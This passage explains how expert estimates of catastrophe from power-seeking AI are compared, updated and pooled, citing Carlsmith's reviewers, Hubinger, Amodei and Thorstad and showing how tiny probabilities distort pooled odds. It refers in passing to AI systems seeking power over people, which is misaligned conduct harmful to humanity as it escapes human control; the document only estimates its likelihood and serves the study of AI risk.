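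Newer estimates can replace the old ones only if they come from the same people and refer to the same event and date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports several well-known estimates, none from Carlsmith's reviewers. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Carlsmith's estimate is also above 10%, but it covers a much longer period and includes futures in which people survive without power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters unrelated to AI seeking power.

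Lifland's estimate depends on which catastrophes it covers. An analyst would need to check the coverage of any later estimate from Lifland, Kokotajlo, Soares, Nanda or Aschenbrenner before using it to replace that person's figure in the spreadsheet.

According to *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Thorstad later came to think that his estimate of 0.00002% was "too generous", and he also doubted that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense. If he lowered his estimate by another factor of ten, the odds pool would fall from 1.28% to about 1.1%, but if he withdrew it because of his methodological doubts, the pool would rise to 3.4%.

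The same essay shows how demanding an estimate like Thorstad's is. By the rule about future probabilities, someone whose estimate is 0.00002% should think there is at most a 0.01% chance that evidence will ever raise it to 0.2%. But Carlsmith also cautioned against taking very small numbers too literally. He imagined someone who, when pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in $10^{50}$ and a moment later changes it to one in $10^{40}$. It would be silly to treat this as a huge change of mind. If that person were one of twelve on a panel, though, the change would multiply the pooled odds by $10^{10/12}$, or nearly seven.
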